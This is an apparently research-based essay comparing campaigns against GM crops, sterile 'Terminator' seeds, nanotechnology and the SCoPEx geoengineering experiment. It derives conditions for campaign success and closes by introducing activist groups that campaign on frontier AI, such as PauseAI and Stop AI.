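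Scholars of social movements had mostly studied how the state helps or hinders a campaign. Drawing on cases like this one, Schurman (2004) argued in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that an industry has its own opportunity structure, made up of economic, organisational and cultural features that make it easier or harder for outsiders to change how companies behave. She considers this structure a primary reason the movement in Western Europe was so effective. In the British case, the economic feature was the concentration of sales in a few chains, and the cultural one was the shops' belief that they depended on their customers' trust.

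A company's internal organisation can also affect how it responds to protest. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, finds that protest weakened the managers who championed biotechnology and divided the companies' leaders. Some companies then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany, but others did not, because they made decisions differently.

European governments acted at about the same time as the supermarkets. Austria and Luxembourg had banned a GM maize in 1997, before the British chains promised anything. New GM crops needed EU approval, and national governments voted on each one. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to do it. This de facto moratorium lasted until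 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn.

By then the EU required labels on food with GM ingredients, apart from small accidental traces. Bernauer writes that labelled foods had already almost disappeared from the market, because manufacturers and retailers preferred to avoid the ingredients. European farmers continued to feed imported GM soya to pigs and chickens, because meat from those animals needed no label.

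### Why did the same campaign fail in America?

American campaigners made similar arguments, but Schurman and Munro (2009) conclude in *Targeting capital* that the American movement had a negligible impact, while the British one effectively closed Britain's market for GM food. They attribute the difference to how food was sold and grown. American supermarkets were more regional and sold fewer products under their own names, so no small group of retailers could change what the whole country ate. American farmers had also adopted GM crops quickly. By 2000, GM varieties made up about half of the country's soya, and a manufacturer who wanted to avoid them would have had to pay for a separate supply.

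Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, give more weight to regulation. They argue that public outrage helped European campaign groups act together, and that the EU's many levels of government gave those groups places to press their case. Producers also split, partly because of the campaigns and partly because seed companies and supermarkets had different interests. In the United States the public was less upset, regulation was more centralised, and seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united. The Food and Drug Administration treated GM food as no riskier in itself than other food, so companies didn't have to label it.

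The two explanations overlap, but they probably account for different parts of the result. GM foods did not return to European shops when the moratorium ended in 2004, which suggests that retailers were the bigger obstacle there. Regulation seems to have mattered more for farming. European farmers have never been allowed to plant more than a very few GM crops, although some, particularly in Spain, have been keen to grow GM maize.

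The case of GM potatoes in the United States also supports Schurman's theory. American campaigners could not change the law or the supermarkets, but they found one small crop with nervous buyers. Monsanto sold a potato that resisted insects, but a few large companies bought most of the potatoes used for chips and fries, and they had brands to protect. Some of them, reportedly including McDonald's, told growers that they didn't want GM potatoes. Monsanto gave up the product in 2001.

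Europeans also gave up little by refusing GM food. Bernauer cites a calculation that worldwide adoption of GM maize and soya would lower the price of maize by 4.9 per cent and soya by 1.7 per cent. The crops helped farmers control weeds and pests, but the food was no tastier or healthier. Medicines made by similar methods clearly benefited the people who took them. *Opposition to transgenic technologies* notes that protesters' posters never mentioned "Frankenpills" and that the world accepted these drugs early.

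### How much was it mad cow disease?

In March 1996, eight months before the soya ships arrived, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The government had told people for years that beef was safe, and it had just lost their trust when officials said the same about GM soya.

This fits Beck's prediction that institutions discredit themselves. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* likewise argues that a crisis in the EU strengthened the coalition against GM crops, which linked the crops' novelty to demands for transparency and public participation. World trade rules helped the other side by lending legitimacy to its claim that scientists could measure the risks.

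But BSE can't be the whole explanation. The tomato purée sold well in Britain just after the beef scandal. In 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about one in six, signed a petition against genetic engineering, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. The scandal probably made British supermarkets more nervous, since they had just watched beef sales collapse, and it made official reassurance less useful to Monsanto.

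The companies also helped their opponents. *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, Schurman and Munro's (2010) short essay on their book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describes how industry scientists' excitement about their work spread to managers, who marketed the seeds aggressively, as they would any product that had cost them millions. Schurman and Munro call this overselling a political mistake because it gave activists room to manoeuvre. But they also think the industry could hardly have behaved otherwise, since everyone inside it shared a culture and saw the technology in much the same way. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, similarly finds that many of the companies thought their work was humanitarian and good for the environment, so they were surprised by the hostility of a public that saw them as secretive and aggressive.

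### Six people and the word "Terminator"

The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI) was a Canadian organisation that studied who controlled seeds. In March 1998 it noticed that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, had obtained an American patent on a way to make plants produce sterile seed.

The method added several pieces of DNA to the plant. One was a gene for a toxin that would kill the seed late in its development, and another piece kept that gene switched off. The plant also carried a gene for an enzyme that could cut out the blocking piece, but this gene stayed inactive until someone treated the seed with a chemical. The company could therefore grow as much seed as it liked and apply the chemical just before selling it. The farmer's crop would grow normally, but none of its seed would sprout, so the farmer would have to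 buy more the next year.

RAFI called the technology "Terminator", also the title of a film about a killer robot. Its owners had called it a "technology protection system", presenting it as a way to protect an investment. RAFI's name described what the technology did to the seed and fitted easily into a headline.

Two months later Monsanto announced that it wanted to buy Delta and Pine Land. PANNA, the North American branch of an international network against pesticides, says the bid made the patent a public relations disaster for Monsanto. The company was already the best-known target of the campaign against GM food.

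RAFI's *Annual Report 1998-99* lists six staff, including a part-time accountant and one person employed by a sister organisation in the United States. The Canadian office spent $360,319 (presumably Canadian dollars) in the year to August 1999, including $156,048 on salaries and benefits, according to its published accounts. The American sister organisation kept separate accounts, so the joint work cost more than this. By comparison, Monsanto had sales of more than $8 billion in 1998. RAFI had about 850 subscribers to its printed bulletin and 2,600 addresses on its English e-mail list.

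It sent those few people to places where decisions were due:

- In May 1998 it held a seminar for delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on the protection of species and their genes, who were meeting in Bratislava. The delegates then asked the treaty's scientific body to study the technology.
- In October 1998 CGIAR, a network of 16 public centres that breed crops for poor countries, said it would not use seed sterilisation in its breeding programmes.
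- By the end of August 1999 supporters in 72 countries had sent more than 7,600 e-mails to the USDA, after RAFI set up a web page for writing to the American agriculture secretary.
- In June 1999 two staff members organised 550 letters to ministers and officials in 130 countries.

These figures come from RAFI itself, which had an obvious interest in looking effective. The reaction of its opponents is better evidence. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, spoke to Monsanto's board. His foundation had paid for a good deal of crop biotechnology. Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator* says Conway raised the possible harm to farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, an estimated 80 per cent of whom depended on saved seed. On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised Conway in a public letter that the company would not commercialise sterile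 seeds. The letter, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999), used RAFI's name for the technology.

At a meeting in Nairobi in May 2000, the convention's member governments recommended that no country approve such seeds, even for field tests, until there was enough scientific data to justify it. Because the recommendation has no end date, people usually call it another de facto moratorium. Members reaffirmed it in 2006. India and Brazil also passed laws against the technology, and nobody has sold a sterile-seed crop.

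RAFI does well on the tests for whether a group caused a result. It raised the matter first, when hardly anyone else had noticed the patent. Shapiro's letter shows that Monsanto was arguing in RAFI's terms, and the convention took up the subject after RAFI's seminar. It is less clear whether Monsanto would have dropped the technology anyway. Shapiro pointed out that the company did not yet own it, that it was at least five years from the market and that it might never work, so Monsanto gave up very little by making the promise. Graham's *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* lists uncertain commercial value among the company's reasons, along with damage to its image and share price, but puts Conway's rebuke above them all. RAFI seems to have influenced Monsanto largely through Conway, whom the company respected, much as Lipsky's theory of third parties would suggest.

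The promise was also narrow. Monsanto kept open the option of seeds that would sprout normally but lose an engineered trait, such as insect resistance, unless the farmer paid again. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) complained about this at once. The USDA later licensed the sterile-seed patents to Delta and Pine Land, as RAFI's *USDA Says Yes to Terminator* (2001) reported. The United States has never joined the convention. Monsanto's first attempt to buy Delta and Pine Land failed, but it bought the company in 2007.

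RAFI was tiny, but it wasn't a citizen group in the sense of depending on volunteers and public support. Its accounts show $462 in donations, while more than four-fifths of its revenue came from grants and its American sister organisation. Its funders included foundations, churches and government aid agencies. It also had consultative status with UN bodies, and by its own account its founders began working on seeds in 1977. The case is good evidence that a group can set an agenda with very little money, but weaker evidence that people who also lack expertise and contacts can do so. RAFI renamed itself the ETC Group in September 2001 and later campaigned on nanotechnology.

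### Where the campaigns lost

American campaigners turned to referendums when consumer pressure failed. Early polls showed that a large majority of Californians favoured a 2012 proposal to require labels on GM food. Monsanto and other companies then helped to fund an opposing campaign, which warned that groceries would become more expensive and spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the supporters of labelling. The proposal lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6. Voters rejected similar proposals in Washington in 2013 and in Colorado and Oregon in 2014. The margin in Oregon was 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

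Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law, which came into force in July 2016. By the end of that month, Congress had replaced it with a national rule that let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers must scan with a phone. The food companies had lost in Vermont but found Congress more sympathetic. Campaigners for labelling did get a national disclosure requirement, which would have been unlikely without Vermont's law, but in a form that few shoppers were likely to notice.

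The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay in approving GM products, and that six of its members had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. By then the EU was approving crops again. The campaign still kept its effect on the market, because no trade ruling could oblige supermarkets such as Tesco to stock GM products.

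A more serious reversal came in 2026, over gene editing. Older methods usually inserted a gene from another species. Newer tools, above all CRISPR, which scientists first described in 2012, can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court sided with French farmers and environmental groups who had argued that gene-edited plants should count as GM. Regulation 2026/1388, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026, largely replaces that position (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

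The law puts plants made with these "new genomic techniques" into two classes. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, the EU will treat it much like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes fall into NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label. The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

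The opponents kept some of what they had won. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that organic farmers may not use NGT-1 or NGT-2 plants, and that national governments can still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants. Seed bags must identify NGT-1 plants, but food made from them needs no label. Plants that tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticide, the two traits that Monsanto and its competitors brought to Europe in 1996, cannot count as NGT-1. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*, which favours biotechnology, criticises this exclusion and says that weedkiller-tolerant crops have helped American farmers to plough less. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simpler route to approval.

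The table records the results on the five levels of influence, with the Cambridge dispute for comparison. The American row leaves out the potatoes.

| Campaign | Attention | Terms of debate | Procedure | Commitment | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | National | Still laboratory safety, but residents judged it | Hearings and a lay review board | City ordinance | Research resumed under slightly stricter rules |
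| GM food in Europe | Very high | Consumer choice and unknown risks, alongside trade | Blocked approvals, then a new approval process | Supermarket promises and labelling laws | Shops removed GM ingredients, but farmers kept GM feed |
| GM food in the United States | Moderate | The right to know, with little effect on views of safety | Several state referendums | A weak national disclosure rule | Most maize and soya became GM |
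| Terminator seeds | International | Farmers' right to save seed | A study and debates under the convention | Monsanto's promise, the convention's recommendation, national laws | Nobody has sold the seeds |

The entry on European shops is the strongest evidence of influence in the last column, because the shops changed products that were already on sale. The Terminator entry is weaker evidence, since the technology might have failed in the greenhouse without any campaign.

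### Were the campaigners wrong about the crops?

Campaigners against GM food often claimed or implied that it was dangerous to eat, which the evidence has not supported. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to health than non-GM crops. Some campaigners kept citing a 2012 study that reported tumours in rats fed GM maize, even after the journal retracted it for using too few rats to support its conclusion. Others blamed GM cotton for suicides among Indian farmers, although the farmers' suicide rate did not rise after they adopted it.

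Critics say the campaigns did damage outside Europe. Bernauer found in 2003 that the split between European and American rules had helped delay GM wheat and rice, and that many developing countries had refused help with the technology for fear of losing exports. In 2002 Zambia's government turned away American food aid because it contained GM maize, although some Zambians were going hungry.

Critics of the campaigns mention Golden Rice most often. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. They published their first results in 2000. Greenpeace and other groups opposed it from the start, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. The Philippine government allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court cancelled the permit in 2024 after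 Greenpeace and a farmers' organisation sued. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade in India alone.

That estimate assumes that the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and some later varieties yielded less than the rice that farmers already grew. Opponents also argued that supplements and a more varied diet would help the same children more. They have a point about the early years, when technical problems caused much of the delay. That defence is harder to make for the 2024 court case, which stopped a crop that regulators had already judged safe.

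Critics of the campaigns have had their own difficulties with evidence and standing. The best known, the British writer Mark Lynas, helped to destroy GM crops in the 1990s, publicly apologised in 2013 and later wrote a book about his change of mind. A sceptical review, The Common Reader's *The Dubious Virtue of Apostasy*, says the book contributes little on GM farming itself. The review also repeats Lynas's account that Nina Fedoroff, a veteran defender of the crops, told him he was saying nothing new but getting a lot of attention. Journalists reported Lynas's arguments after ignoring the same ones from scientists, so scientific standing didn't guarantee that side a hearing either.

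Campaigners reply that safety was never their only argument. Schurman and Munro say that the campaigners had worked out a political analysis of what the technology would mean for society and the environment, and were not simply against science. RAFI, for instance, objected to who would own the seeds, an objection that feeding trials could not answer. Some of the campaigners' practical warnings also came true. As farmers sprayed Roundup on more land, weeds evolved resistance to it, and companies responded with crops that tolerate older weedkillers as well. But in 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies and found that, on average, farmers who adopted GM crops used 37 per cent less pesticide and earned 68 per cent more profit. Most of that benefit came from crops that resist insects.

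The Terminator campaign presents a similar difficulty. Many people fear that GM crops will cross with wild plants or a neighbour's crop, and sterile seed might have limited that. RAFI opposed the seed because it would harm farmers who save seed. Farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed each year, because saved hybrid seed grows into an uneven crop, but many of the poorest farmers don't grow hybrids.

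Strict regulation may also have worked against the campaigners' aim of limiting corporate power. Getting a GM crop approved in several countries costs tens of millions of dollars, which Monsanto could afford but a university or small seed company usually could not. Seed companies were already merging for other reasons, and by 2018, when Bayer bought Monsanto, four companies sold more than half of the world's commercial seed.

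## Which conditions recur, and do they hold outside those cases?

A campaign can be wrong about a hazard and win, or right about it and lose, so success must depend on something else. Seven conditions recur in the campaigns over reactors and crops. Loose versions of them would fit any outcome, so these are strict enough to be wrong:

1. A veto point that citizens can reach. A court, council, licensing body or electorate can stop the project, doesn't answer to its promoters, and will hear an outsider's objection.
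2. A firm that fears for its brand. The project needs a company that sells under its own name to people who could easily shop elsewhere, and that company would lose little by refusing to take part.
3. Dissenting experts. Before the decision, people qualified in the subject publicly dispute the official assessment.
4. A focusing event that fits. An accident or disclosure happens before the decision, and campaigners have already been describing the danger in terms that explain it.
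5. A commercially weak industry. The promoters were losing money or customers before the campaign reached its height, or were years from having a product.
6. A simple demand. A stranger could repeat it in one sentence, and the body that receives it could meet it alone.
7. Allies inside government. Someone in office with a formal part in the decision takes the campaign's side beforehand.

A campaign that changed conduct without one of these conditions shows that the condition is not required. A condition also explains little if losing campaigns met it as often as winning ones.

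The table's entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute. The last column shows the highest level of influence each episode reached, whatever the cause.

| Episode | Veto point | Brand | Experts | Event | Weak industry | Simple demand | Allies | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyhl | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Conduct |
| Zwentendorf | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Conduct |
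| Seabrook | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conduct, mostly for financial reasons |
| Creys-Malville | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Attention |
| Freeze | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Commitment, non-binding |
| Cambridge | Yes | No | Yes | No | No industry yet | Yes | Yes | Conduct, slightly |
| GM food in Europe | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Conduct |
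| GM food in the United States | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Commitment, weak |
| Terminator seeds | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Commitment, perhaps conduct |

Almost every campaign, including the failed one at Creys-Malville, had a simple demand and the support of some experts, so neither condition explains why some won and others lost. Both may still be necessary, since a group with neither would probably never have become famous enough to appear in the table.

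A focusing event, an ally in the state government and an industry in trouble can all help, but none is required. Wyhl's opponents succeeded without a focusing event or a state government ally, and Zwentendorf's opponents succeeded when the industry was not in trouble.

The condition that stands out is a veto point. The three campaigns that most clearly changed conduct, at Wyhl, at Zwentendorf and over GM food in Europe, all had one, while the two without one, at Creys-Malville and for the Freeze, did not change conduct at the time. A supermarket worried about its brand can block a product much as a court can, because it can refuse to stock it and will listen to people whom the manufacturer can ignore. Veto points and nervous brands are therefore better treated as one condition, that someone outside the project can block it.

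The power to refuse isn't enough, since the Cambridge council could have kept its ban and chose not to. Experts, allies and a weak industry probably matter mainly because they give those who hold that power a reason to use it, or make refusing easier.

If this is right, a campaign that gets plenty of publicity should win inquiries and promises but change little in practice when nobody has the power to refuse consent. If a campaign opposes a single project that needs someone else's consent, it should be able to stop the project with few resources. Nanotechnology provides a case of the first kind and solar geoengineering a case of the second.

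### The nanotechnology moratorium

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, becomes transparent when its particles are small enough, so sunscreen makers use it.

In the summer of 2002 the ETC Group, formerly RAFI, urged governments to keep new products containing engineered nanoparticles off the market. The University of Lausanne's *ETC Group* says the group did so because companies were already selling hundreds of such products without specific rules or toxicological studies. The New York Times covered the call in August. According to the Foresight Institute's *Opposition to Nanotechnology*, the article focused on ETC's concern that the particles could enter living cells and build up in animals' organs, and also reported that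 both critics and advocates of the technology wanted much more money for research on the risks.

ETC Group published an 80-page report the following January. In its announcement, *The Big Down* (2003), ETC complained that regulators saw no need to examine many of the products because they were tiny versions of conventional compounds. ETC also tried to rename the field "Atomtechnology", but the name never caught on the way "Terminator" had.

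Semiconductor Digest (2003) lists what ETC was demanding by then: an end to all research on molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule), the moratorium on new nanomaterials, an international forum to evaluate new technologies, and a UN-led effort to monitor corporations. The magazine introduced ETC as a group that had helped to keep GM products out of Europe and Africa, and that reputation probably worried the industry more than anything in the report.

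Prince Charles then took an interest, reportedly after reading ETC's work. A contributor to Physics World recalls banner headlines about self-replicating robots turning the planet into "grey goo", a phrase the prince later denied using. In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academies for science and engineering, to investigate.

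The academies published their report on 29 July 2004. They saw no case for a moratorium and did not think regulators needed to worry about self-replicating robots. But they agreed that a chemical could be more toxic as nanoparticles than in its ordinary form, and they recommended that regulators treat the nanoparticles as a new substance. They also wanted factories and laboratories to handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. Before companies put nanoparticle ingredients in consumer products, a scientific committee would assess them. These recommendations would have changed the relations of definition, because a company could no longer have relied on safety tests of the ordinary chemical.

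The government had also asked the academies about ethical and social questions, which gave them a broader remit than the committee that had assessed GM crops in Britain. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed that committee's former chair, who recalled that approving one crop was easy, but that nobody had a way to add up the effects if every farmer grew several. Concerns about consumer choice and corporate control fell outside the assessment, so people who held them had to argue about safety instead.

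ETC Group had lost on its main demand but was fairly pleased, counting "more hits than misses" in its *UK Report* (2004). It noted that the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, also wanted strong rules to protect workers. That September, two researchers at the think tank Demos argued that companies would suffer a GM-style backlash unless public debate began earlier in the research, as Pincock reported in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*.

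It is unclear how much of this ETC caused. Lovy (2004) asked Sean Murdock, an American advocate for the industry, whether groups like ETC had forced the issue. Murdock doubted it. An American centre for research on nanotechnology and the environment had won its grant before ETC said anything, and he thought the government had planned for such questions in its programme from the start because of what had happened to agricultural biotechnology. If he was right, the campaign against GM crops had influenced nanotechnology policy before anyone campaigned on nanotechnology.

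Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and found the same fear in the early ones. These often presented GM food as a promising technology that an ill-informed public had stifled, and usually proposed educating the public as the remedy. ETC had helped to get officials and scientists talking about risk early, but many of those officials and scientists wanted the conversation so that people would accept the products.

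No government imposed the nanotechnology moratorium. In 2009 the EU did adopt a rule that has required cosmetics companies to label nanoparticle ingredients since 2013. American spending on the environmental, health and safety risks rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, but by Bosso's figures that was only about 5 per cent of federal nanotechnology research. ETC Group later estimated in *The Big Downturn?* that governments had invested more than $50 billion by the end of 2009, which it considered too much for them to retreat.

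Nanotechnology nearly had a focusing event in March 2006, when dozens of people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a bathroom and glass spray called Magic Nano. ETC repeated its call for a moratorium, but German officials then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Bosso thinks fundamental reform of the American rules is unlikely without a perceived crisis. Another reason for the calm, according to an article in The Scientist, is that rearranging ordinary materials does not offend people's ideas of how the world ought to be, whereas altering DNA does.

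This is roughly what we would expect from the list. ETC had some political sympathy, and qualified people shared its doubts. Jaspers quotes a politician from the Green group in the European Parliament who wanted to stop big business from winning "the regulation race". The demand for a moratorium was easy to repeat, but no authority could have met it alone, because nanoparticles went into many unrelated products that no single licence covered. Cosmetics brands might have been nervous, but their customers liked transparent sunscreen. The campaign influenced procedure and secured a modest commitment, but manufacturers kept making the particles.

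### A balloon in northern Sweden

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, as the particles from a large volcanic eruption do. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard wanted to release a small quantity of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. They planned the first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in the homeland of the indigenous Sámi people. That flight would only test the equipment, without releasing any particles.

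The flight was originally planned for the American Southwest. The Raven, a commentator's newsletter, says in *Saami indigenous back down Gates-funded geoengineering experiment* that the team moved the flight because of the pandemic. The Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project*, a letter from indigenous organisations, attributes the move to indigenous protests in the Southwest.

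The Saami Council represents Sámi organisations in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that the council had never considered geoengineering until February 2021, when the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group told it about the planned SCoPEx flight. Other campaigners were already writing to the government. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021) reminded three ministers that the state owned the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), which operates Esrange.

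On 24 February the Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee that Harvard had appointed to oversee the project. Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021) objected that almost all the committee's members were American and that nobody had consulted the Sámi. The project's team had argued that no single experiment should have to settle whether solar geoengineering was ethical, or whether research would lead to its use, since other fields of research did not have to meet that requirement. The Council and its allies replied that this technology was too dangerous for the usual rules, so those questions had to be answered first.

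The two sides disagreed much more about the burden of proof than about the balloon. *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) reports that the Council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, accepted that the first test carried limited risks but objected to what it would lead to. The Council turned down a meeting with the researchers because a dialogue would look like a negotiation in which a few adjustments could make the tests acceptable. Keith replied that most climate scientists did not share the Council's view of the danger, and that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government.

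Either Harvard's committee or SSC could stop the flight. SSC's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) said on 7 March that the committee would first have to recommend the flight. SSC would then make the final decision, and would fly only if it found the test legal and "ethically appropriate". At the end of March, SSC called off the flight with Harvard's agreement. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes SSC's remark that the scientific community was divided. Meanwhile, the committee recommended consultation in Sweden before any flight, which would probably delay it until 2022.

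The SCoPEx balloon never flew. Harvard announced in March 2024 that Keutsch had given up the experiment, after the team suspended work on it the previous August (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). ETC Group (2024), which had opposed the project since 2015, called this a victory for civil society and indigenous organisations. Keutsch told a reporter that it was time to focus on other research (Scientific American, *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*). But Keith, who had left for the University of Chicago in 2023, said that critical coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead (Frumkin and Peng, *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*).

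The evidence that objections stopped the 2021 flight is good. The objections came first, the committee responded by asking to hear from the Sámi, and the cancellation followed within five weeks. The evidence linking the objections to the final decision is weaker, because three years had passed and one of the project's two leaders had moved.

The list fits this case too. The campaigners had veto points they could reach, scientists were divided, and SSC could meet the demand alone. No industry had money at stake, and stopping one balloon cost Sweden almost nothing. The campaigners needed no accident, and there is no sign that they needed a minister's help. The Council also objected early. *Dimming the midnight sun?* notes that indigenous peoples have learned to refuse a project before anyone has spent much on it. This matches Kolb's finding that anti-nuclear movements did best where governments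 had not yet invested.

But the Saami Council had more standing than a typical citizen group. It has a permanent place at the Arctic Council, the forum of the Arctic states, and it could appeal to a UN declaration on indigenous peoples' right to give or withhold consent. Scientists obtained a local indigenous organisation's consent for a cloud-brightening experiment near Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and that experiment went ahead.

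The victory was also narrow, because Harvard still studies solar geoengineering, though without this experiment. Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, quotes the economist Gernot Wagner's worry that when responsible researchers hold back, irresponsible people have more room to act. Wagner had some grounds for this, since in 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and stopped only after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering.

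### How far can eleven cases be trusted?

Researchers study famous campaigns, and many became famous because they succeeded. If nine of ten successful campaigns had dissenting experts, but so did 90 of 100 forgotten ones, having such experts wouldn't explain the successes. The table includes failures, but even these drew thousands of marchers or millions of voters. It therefore can't show how a group first gets noticed, which may be the hardest step for a group with no money.

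There are also too few cases, because seven conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and nine episodes can cover at most nine of those. The cases are not independent either. The same small organisation, as RAFI or ETC, took part in the campaigns over Terminator seeds, nanotechnology and SCoPEx, so some of the apparent effect of favourable conditions may be due to the skill of a few experienced people.

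The conditions also tend to occur together, and some cause others. An accident can make experts speak out, which makes it safer for a politician to change sides, after which investors become nervous. It is hard to say which of these stopped the project, and hindsight makes it harder, because an industry that collapsed looks as if it had always been weak.

Nanotechnology and SCoPEx fit the list of conditions, but anyone who writes such a list today already knows how those cases ended. A fairer test would start from every project of one kind, including those nobody opposed, and record the conditions before the outcome was known. Kolb came closest when he counted all the reactors each country had planned. Until someone does the same for other technologies, the claim that campaigners need somebody able to refuse is a well-supported guess.

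### Beck's predictions after the historical cases

Beck was mostly right that issues arise outside parliament. Local farmers, biologists and seed campaigners raised their concerns before the parties did. Many of these people were specialists, however, so this is weaker support for the idea that ordinary citizens notice hazards first. The American government was already paying for some research on the risks of nanotechnology when ETC began working on the issue.

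The cases also support his expectation of unlikely coalitions, and SCoPEx is better evidence than most. The Sámi had often been at odds with environmental organisations, which promoted wind farms on reindeer pasture and protected the wolves and lynx that eat reindeer. The Saami Council still signed a letter with three such organisations, and it added a claim to be consulted that the other three could not make.

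His prediction that firms may give way before governments holds for companies that can lose retail customers, such as Shell and the British supermarkets, but not in general. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize before any British supermarket made a promise, and electricity companies seldom abandoned a reactor because the public disliked it.

The cases give the least support to the idea that media access and counter-experts matter more than money. The Freeze had enormous coverage and well-qualified supporters, but missile deployment did not depend on either. Richer opponents also defeated the Californian labelling proposal. RAFI did beat Monsanto, though over a product that Monsanto could easily do without. Across the cases, access to someone with the power to refuse mattered more than publicity or expertise.

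The historical record is not enough to test properly whether institutions discredit themselves through accidents. Three Mile Island and BSE damaged trust in the authorities, but some of the opposition to reactors and GM crops grew independently of those events. A better test would compare trust before and after an accident in places with and without a campaign. The cases do show that campaigners don't have to wait for a disaster to win, since the opponents of Zwentendorf and SCoPEx won before either project had harmed anyone.

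## Who campaigns on frontier AI, with what resources and what message?

The opponents of Zwentendorf and SCoPEx each had one project to stop and knew who could stop it. Most groups that campaign on frontier AI want several companies, in more than one country, to stop work on their best systems. These groups disagree about how long the halt should last, how far to go to get it, and what reason to give the public.

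### The groups

PauseAI started in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier AI development. It is now a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted in October 2026. Its volunteers march, hand out leaflets and give talks, but it forbids them to break the law. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and AI engineer, runs PauseAI Global, and Joseph Miller has suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch.

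Holly Elmore founded the American branch, PauseAI US. By September 2026 it and PauseAI Global had "recently split acrimoniously", according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author sides with Global but doesn't explain the quarrel. Americans who want to join must now choose between a national group and an international one that may expand into their country.

Stop AI exists because some people found PauseAI too cautious. Two activists who had met through PauseAI founded it in San Francisco in 2024 to use civil disobedience (Morgan, 2026). They wanted a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most mental tasks) and on superintelligence (AI that surpasses them). Members have blocked the doors of office buildings and chained them shut. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked onto a stage to hand Sam Altman, the chief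 executive of OpenAI, a subpoena to appear at their trial. Stop AI hoped to make a jury consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. A trial can get the group a hearing for little money, but a judge decides how much of the argument the jury hears, and defendants risk prison. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. She is believed to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

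Stop the AI Race is smaller and its demand is more cautious. It asks the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all the other companies do.

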